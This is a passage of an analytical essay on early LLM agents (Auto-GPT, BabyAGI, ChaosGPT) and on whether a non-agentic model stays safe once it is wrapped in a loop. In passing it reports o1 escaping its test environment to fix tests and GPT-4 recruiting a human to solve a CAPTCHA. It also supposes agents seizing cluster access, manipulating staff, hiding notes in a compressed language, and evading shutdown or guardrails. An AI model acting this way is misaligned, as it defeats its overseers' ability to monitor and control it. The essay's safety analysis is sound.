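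"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems", a paper from OpenAI, suggested that agents in high-stakes dealings could carry an identifier that leads back to a responsible person. A rough version of this already existed for ChaosGPT. The press never learned who ran ChaosGPT, but it called OpenAI's official API, so OpenAI presumably had an account on file.

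## What critics and safety researchers concluded

While OpenAI was working out who should answer for an agent's mistakes, people outside the company were arguing about what Auto-GPT and BabyAGI had shown. Several of them reached the same conclusion about the non-agency claim, by roughly these steps:

1. A chat model by itself is not an agent.
2. A short public script makes the model part of a system that is an agent.
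3. Anyone with API access can run the script.
4. So safety inferred from the model's lack of agency doesn't carry over to the ways people use it.

Mowshowitz was the bluntest. In April 2023 he called keeping AIs from being agents "Plan A" and pointed out that the plan fails as soon as somebody deliberately puts a model in a loop. He wrote that people had just had their chance to refrain from doing so, and it "didn't go great".

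The argument doesn't really need its opening premise that GPT-4 was not an agent on its own. If GPT-4 had been one, the non-agency claim would have been false before anyone wrote a script. GPT-4 fits the premise well enough, since it stopped after each answer. Later models fit it less well, because OpenAI began training them to choose function calls in June 2023, and companies later used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving long problems.

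*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further, claiming that training for effectiveness tends to make models more driven. Its two examples don't fully support this claim. In the first, the page says an early GPT-4 "thought up" a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, but ARC had included hiring people through TaskRabbit among the tasks. In the second, OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix broken tests, but it could do this only because a scaffold ran its commands.

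Not everyone could run the script with GPT-4, because OpenAI had a waitlist for developers. Mowshowitz counted himself among "us clowns without proper access" who had to use GPT-3.5. OpenAI could also close an account, which would stop any loop that depended on it. A defender can therefore still make a real safety claim about who can use the model and who monitors its use. That claim depends on OpenAI's servers and staff, so it fails for a model that people can download and run themselves.

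The conclusion is also modest, because it removes only one reason for feeling safe and is consistent with the fact that Auto-GPT was mostly harmless.

### Who chose the steps

An objector can argue that the AutoGPT and BabyAGI loops revealed nothing special about GPT-4, because any tool can be part of an agent, and a hammer doesn't become unsafe when a carpenter uses it.

The reply is that in both programs, the script kept the cycle going, but the model's text determined what to do next. A carpenter without a hammer can still plan a shelf, whereas Auto-GPT without GPT-4 had a list of commands but no plan.

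Some experiments support this. In the household games, the same Auto-GPT script won far more often with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. Changing the model would have made little difference if the script had been choosing the steps. The scaffold mattered too, as Voyager's success in Minecraft showed, because it determines what information the model gets before each choice and what happens after a bad one. But even in Voyager, GPT-4 wrote the programs that controlled the character.

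The objection is more convincing against some later programs. A model that fills in one block of a workflow on AutoGPT's platform is much closer to the hammer, because the user has arranged most of the steps.

Google Maps is somewhere in between. If somebody connected it to a self-driving car, its output would determine every turn, and the result would be an agent under Karnofsky's two-step definition. But it could still only choose routes. Users can give GPT-4 nearly any goal they can put into words, so the same script could produce a shopping assistant or ChaosGPT. This generality made wrapping GPT-4 in a loop matter more than wrapping a route planner.

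### Who had held the claim

The argument would prove little if nobody had ever relied on non-agency for safety. Karnofsky made the clearest such claim before April 2023, though he was writing about AGI. In a passage that Gwern quotes at length, he wrote that a tool-AGI "has no motivations and no driving utility function of any kind", and that it would be "far more safe than an AGI running in agent mode".

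Others who liked the idea were less confident. In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, an early exchange about Karnofsky's objection, one participant discussed a medical AI whose terrifying report drives the patient to suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. The participant saw this as agent-like behaviour, because a proper tool would work out its answer separately from how it presents it. But they admitted that the more precisely they drew the distinction, the less sure they were that nearly all powerful AIs of the near future would be tools. GPT-4 arguably fails to meet this definition of a tool even without a loop, since human feedback shaped the content and wording of its answers together.

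There is little evidence that anyone relied on the claim that GPT-4 was not an agent. OpenAI's system card listed "agentic" behaviour as a concern, and Altman's remark about a tool came after AutoGPT and BabyAGI. In April 2023 a commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* wrote that people had been wrong "to take comfort in the meme that “GPT-N is not an agent”", but this is second-hand evidence of an informal belief. AutoGPT and BabyAGI therefore undermined a comforting assumption and one side of an old theoretical debate, but they did not refute any safety case published by OpenAI.

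### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern had predicted in 2016 that people would turn tools into agents, and gave an economic reason and a technical one. The economic reason is that a person who checks each step slows everything down. If the person takes up a share $h$ of the total time, then speeding up the rest of the process can never make it more than

$$\frac{1}{h}$$

times as fast. In Gwern's example, a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can never become more than twice as fast, however good the program gets.

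The same arithmetic applies to Auto-GPT's approval step, which slows a run proportionally more as the model gets faster. Suppose the model takes 20 seconds per step and the user takes 10 seconds to read the command and press "y". Dropping the approval makes the run 1.5 times as fast. If a later model takes 2 seconds per step, dropping it makes the run six times as fast.

Checking also becomes less useful as the machine improves. Gwern describes a form of chess in which people play with computer help. At first the humans chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 human errors, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

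The prediction came true, but not quite for the reason Gwern gave. Auto-GPT was slower than people on GAIA and often lost money for its users, so competition can't explain why so many of them ran it. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the simpler explanation that machine-learning researchers love making things. Commercial pressure came later, when agents could finish some jobs.

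Gwern's technical reason is that agents should also be more intelligent. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do anything a tool can do and should never perform worse, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. Auto-GPT had no such training, and it did worse than GPT-4 alone on GAIA's middle level. The claim fits the newer models better because companies have trained them by reinforcement learning, which most of Gwern's essay is about.

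A related worry is that the tool itself might recommend its conversion into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* considers a person who asks a tool for the best plan using the resources they control. Those resources include the tool, which may be smarter than anyone else available, so the best plan may well involve letting it act. GPT-4 wrote the code for BabyAGI, but Nakajima already wanted an autonomous founder when he asked for the code, so at most the tool helped with a conversion its user had chosen.

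### Weak agents early

Mowshowitz reasoned that if people are certain to build agents anyway, they should start while the models are weak. Otherwise, developers might spend years improving a superhuman question-answering model, and then someone would quickly turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. He called this danger an "agent overhang". Agents that improve gradually give people chances to notice and correct problems.

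A reader of *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* suggested why the early trouble might be survivable. If a later Auto-GPT broke into a computer cluster, or talked IT staff into giving it access, while pursuing some other goal, OpenAI could stop it by cutting off its API access, and the incident might frighten governments into acting. Cutting off API access would not stop an agent running on a downloaded model.

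The argument depends on people recognising a warning when they get one. Mowshowitz saw this problem and asked whether anyone would commit in advance to what would alarm them. He took up a suggestion by Amjad Masad, a software executive, that the real test of an agent is whether it can make money. One of Mowshowitz's readers thought that how an agent made money mattered more than whether it did, and that profiting from small price differences would be only slightly alarming, while profiting by manipulating what people do would be extremely alarming.

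Mowshowitz also proposed testing for power-seeking in an online game where players can buy extra accounts with game money. A language model would control a character and be told to collect as much gold as possible. Taking over would be the best strategy, though nobody would tell the model to do it. He noted that the test isn't fully contained, since a character that can talk to human players might recruit them outside the game.

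Early agents also have drawbacks. People learn from them how to build better scaffolds, and they attract investors, as AutoGPT soon did. A long run of harmless failures may also lead people to dismiss the next one. Mowshowitz could answer that all this would happen anyway, which was hard to deny in April 2023. *LLMs as a planning overhang* goes further and considers speeding up research on agents while slowing down work on tools that plan. This seems inconsistent with its premise that nobody can restrain the people who build agents, since it is hard to see who would then restrain companies that sell profitable chatbots.

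Mowshowitz made a list of forecasts, most without dates, and expected many of them to look silly within weeks. They have held up rather well:

| Forecast in April 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents stay very limited in the short term, with no string of major incidents or successes | Right, judging by the reviews and benchmarks of 2023 |
| The most useful agents are less general and less automatic | Right for BabyCatAGI and AutoGPT's later platform |
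| Prompt injection becomes a major problem | OpenAI acknowledged such an exploit within two months |
| Important economic effects begin with models like GPT-4.5, or in about a year | Somewhat early, since fairly dependable coding and research agents took well over a year to arrive |
| Agents built on GPT-5 are much more robust | Right, since METR's time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 for GPT-5 |
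| By the end of 2023, agents are loose on the internet and nobody can control them or shut them down | No well-known agent of 2023 fits this |

The most serious forecast had a firm date, and it failed. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI needed somebody else's model for every step, and the agents that ARC's team tested that year could complete only the easiest of its tasks. The forecaster also expected a popular game world full of AI characters within the year, but that forecast is hard to score because he didn't define "popular".

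His good record on ordinary matters somewhat supports his view of how agents would develop, but it doesn't show that building them early made anyone safer. Showing that would require an example of a precaution that people took because of a warning from weak agents. The security rules in OpenAI's plugins come closest, but OpenAI wrote those before Auto-GPT existed.

### Causal models and stable goals

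The writer Sarah Constantin agreed that a powerful agent with its own goals could destroy humanity and might be impossible to stop, but she didn't think Auto-GPT was an early version of one. In *Why I am not an AI doomer*, an April 2023 essay that readers discussed on LessWrong, she argued that agency requires both causal reasoning (working out what would follow from an action) and goals that survive a change in how the agent represents the world.

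The dinner example illustrates this second requirement. If the program's notes list the guests by name and a later file lists them by seat number, a program with a stable goal would still keep nuts away from the allergic guest, now called seat four. Constantin's own example was that a chess engine trained on one way of writing down positions generally can't play from another.

Auto-GPT's record supports her view. The program repeated the user's goal in every prompt, so the goal was never missing from the model's input, but the model still swapped songs without mentioning it and wrote a privacy policy that allowed what the user had forbidden.

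Mowshowitz accepted that this weakness might be fatal to the current version. But he expected "the whole internet tinkering at this for years" to fix it with better scaffolds, and thought a good model of the world would have to include causes. He was most confident in rejecting Constantin's claim that there was not much money in solving these problems. He couldn't imagine people failing to see a payoff in real agents.

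One reader on LessWrong thought Constantin had looked for agency in the wrong place. The reader compared a language model to the rulebook in the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following instructions without understanding the language. In this reader's view, the agent is the whole room. Similarly, no single neuron in a brain pursues a goal. This again raises the question of where to draw the system boundary. It weakens any argument that a loop cannot be an agent because its model isn't one, but it doesn't show that Auto-GPT as a whole worked well.

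About a year later, in *Rethinking AI*, Constantin withdrew much of the essay. She wrote that she had "seriously underrated the AI industry" by assuming that researchers with unusual ideas would struggle to get funding. She now expected companies to build fully intelligent minds eventually. But she still believed that something special about goal-seeking lets people and other mammals protect themselves and gather resources, and that no current model had it.

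Constantin used "agent" for something far more demanding than a program that picks its own steps. Auto-GPT was not an agent in that sense, and she was right not to fear that it would take over the world. But a program can buy the wrong plane ticket or send a thousand fraudulent emails without any instinct for self-protection. Her argument is an incapacity claim about one very large danger, and like other incapacity claims it needs fresh evidence with each new model. The growth in METR's time horizons suggests that agents have become much better at persisting with a task, although tasks with clear instructions rarely test whether an agent keeps its goal when its picture of the world changes.

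### Plans in English

Seth Herd, who wrote *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, was frightened by ChaosGPT but encouraged that its goals and plans, like those of every other Auto-GPT run, were in English. People can read them, unlike the numbers inside a neural network. Herd thought this might make important parts of AI safety much easier than most researchers had expected.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini developed the idea into a full argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They define a language agent as a system that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its beliefs, goals and plans as sentences, and they name AutoGPT and BabyAGI as examples. They compare it with agents trained entirely by reward, which often learn to do something their designers didn't intend. Researchers once rewarded such a system for the height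 of the underside of a red Lego brick, hoping that it would stack the brick on a blue one, but it flipped the red brick over instead. A language agent could get the instruction in plain English, and a model like GPT-4 can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it.

Similarly, a system rewarded for opening chests with keys kept collecting keys even when it had more than enough. A language agent can distinguish the means from the end because both are written down.

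Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then revised an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith of the risk that people lose control of AGI, assuming that somebody builds it. Each row in the table assumes that the rows above it are true:

| Claim | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than equally capable unsafe AGI | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
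| This permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four together | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

They summarise the effect as a reduction of about one order of magnitude, but their examples give reductions by factors of 200 and 5. The difference comes from the numbers they assign to "very substantial" and "moderate" reductions. They admit that precise probabilities are hard to give here, so the table is best read as an illustration of how separate reductions multiply.

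The history of Auto-GPT gives them considerable support. Reviewers could tell where its runs went wrong because they could read them. Piltch saw the plan for a user test before he approved it, which would have been impossible with a system that only moved a robot's arm.

The log recorded a user test that never took place. A readable plan may not accurately describe what the program did or why the model chose to do it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which models explained their answers without mentioning the hint in the prompt that had swayed them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini weren't much troubled by this, partly because the researchers had biased the prompts on purpose. But when a program browses the web in a loop, text written by strangers becomes part of its prompts, and some of those strangers will also bias it on purpose.

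Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argued that a model inside a language agent would find it hard to pursue secret goals, because nobody tells it that its outputs control an agent. This was wrong about Auto-GPT, one of their own examples, whose prompt gave the model a name, a role and an instruction to choose a command. Their point about memory is stronger. If a model's weights don't change between calls, it can only continue a long scheme by leaving itself notes, which people can read.

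Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested that the safest route to AGI might be to keep a model like GPT-4 and improve its memory and its ability to act. Developers mostly did the opposite. The large gains came from better models, many of them trained by reinforcement learning, so the distinction between language agents and reward-trained agents is now less clear. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had predicted that money would go to reinforcement learning if language agents performed worse.

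Agents might also stop writing their notes in English. A reader of Herd's post pointed out that they could run more cheaply if they used a compressed language of their own. Herd replied that the savings looked useful but not dramatic, and that developers would want readable notes for fixing bugs.

Readable plans improve safety only if someone who would object to them reads them. ChaosGPT's plans were clear, but its user wanted them carried out. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini excluded such cases from the start by limiting their claim to accidental loss of control. When another philosopher, Yum, argued that agents which reliably follow instructions are also more useful to malicious people, Kirk-Giannini replied that the earlier paper was only about misalignment and that he shared many of Yum's concerns. Herd took misuse more seriously from the outset. He concluded that the world would eventually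 need very strong monitoring, "including breaking all encryption", which is a severe drawback for an approach meant to be safer because its agents are easy to read.

### What the failures counted against

The LessWrong sceptic who was unimpressed by ChaosGPT thought the failures that spring were evidence against language-model agents in general, because even a crude scaffold should bring out a capable model's abilities.

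Another commenter disagreed, based on experience running Dungeons & Dragons games in ChatGPT. With no special set-up, the model acting as game master eventually lost track of the story. Asking for a summary and starting again helped, and using a second model to continually prune the conversation helped more. The same model ran a much better game with better memory. The commenter guessed that Auto-GPT's method of pasting in up to 2,500 tokens of loosely related old text could be worse than no memory.

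Both had a point. With the same model, Voyager beat Auto-GPT so thoroughly that the crude-scaffold argument can't be right in general. Yet even with METR's more careful software, GPT-4 could complete only tasks of a few minutes, which suggests that the model was the main limit. The sceptic had allowed that a stronger model might change the result, which is roughly what happened.

A third commenter, who had spent several days with both programs, found that Auto-GPT wandered off task even when writing blog posts from a list, a job that ChatGPT seemed to handle well. The commenter realised how much steering they normally did themselves, by giving hints and asking for rewrites. Impressions of a chat model, good or bad, therefore partly reflect the user, who supplies some of the competence and some of the restraint.

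### Safety outside the model

None of these arguments gives a complete answer to misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that no safeguard inside the model could fully prevent it. Their main example is a phishing email, which may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is never shown to the model, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

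This argument doesn't depend on loops, since a single chat request is enough. A loop that splits up a harmful job makes the problem more serious, but a loop can also make a harmful request easier to detect. Auto-GPT put the goal into every main prompt, so the model often had more information about the purpose of a request than it would have in a chat. A model has a fair chance of detecting a harmful goal when the scaffold states it honestly, so the problem is a user who writes the scaffold to hide it.

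Narayanan and Kapoor wanted most defences placed outside the model, such as in email filters. They thought companies that host models should look for misuse across an account's whole history, since hundreds of queries reveal more than a single query does. They also wanted testers to find out what the best attack can now achieve, rather than whether misuse is possible, which it always is. They argued that outsiders should run these tests, because a developer that builds the most powerful hacking agent it can may have to admit that it is selling a dangerous product it cannot fix, which gives it a reason not to look. This would explain why a developer's own scaffold might be a poor guide to what other people's scaffolds can do.

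Narayanan and Kapoor's title claims more than their argument does. They accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, and that models should refuse to produce it. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that the skill lies in choosing between them. They disagree mostly about how much belongs in each. The helper's refusal to research weapons for ChaosGPT slightly supports Cullen, but the program then ran a Google search, which slightly supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

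McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers normally assess a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that means particular roads, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with "upstream" work on frontier models, which typically looks beyond any specific application. Neither approach fits Auto-GPT well. Upstream tests of GPT-4 alone missed the scaffold, and downstream assessment is difficult because a program that accepts any goal has no specific setting to test it in.

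### A Scientist AI in a loop

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, and his colleagues recently revived the idea of making AI safer by not making it an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would use them to answer questions, both with an explicit measure of uncertainty. Karnofsky expected AGI to be a tool by default, but Bengio's team thinks companies are heading towards agents and that somebody has to build a non-agentic alternative deliberately.

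The obvious worry is that someone will do to a Scientist AI what Richards did to GPT-4. A short program could ask it how likely each possible action $A$ is to achieve a goal $G$, given the data $D$, and then carry out the best one:

$$A^{*}=\arg\max_{A}\;P(G\mid A, D)$$

This is Karnofsky's 2011 program with a better predictor. The more accurate the Scientist AI is, the more capable an agent somebody could build from it.

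Bengio and colleagues propose using the Scientist AI, among other uses, as a guardrail on agents that people build despite the risks. Before such an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. A system built to give honest probabilities should do this better than BabyAGI's proposed "safety agent", which would presumably have relied on GPT-4.

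A guardrail that checks actions one at a time would need a very strict risk threshold when an agent takes many actions. If it allows any action with up to a 0.1% chance of causing harm, an agent that takes 50 such actions could have nearly a 5% chance of causing harm at least once, assuming the risks are independent. The guardrail would also need to check the whole plan, not just single steps.

The guardrail also works only if someone installs it. A careful company could do so, and its agent would probably be safer than one that relies on GPT-4's refusals. Someone who wants a harmful agent would leave the guardrail out, much as Auto-GPT's users could switch off approval. Bengio's design is therefore a serious response to the fear that a powerful AI will develop its own goals and deceive people about them, but stopping a user who supplies the goal and writes the loop also requires safeguards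 outside the model. These include controls on who can query the system, monitoring of their queries, and enough security to prevent anyone from stealing a copy.
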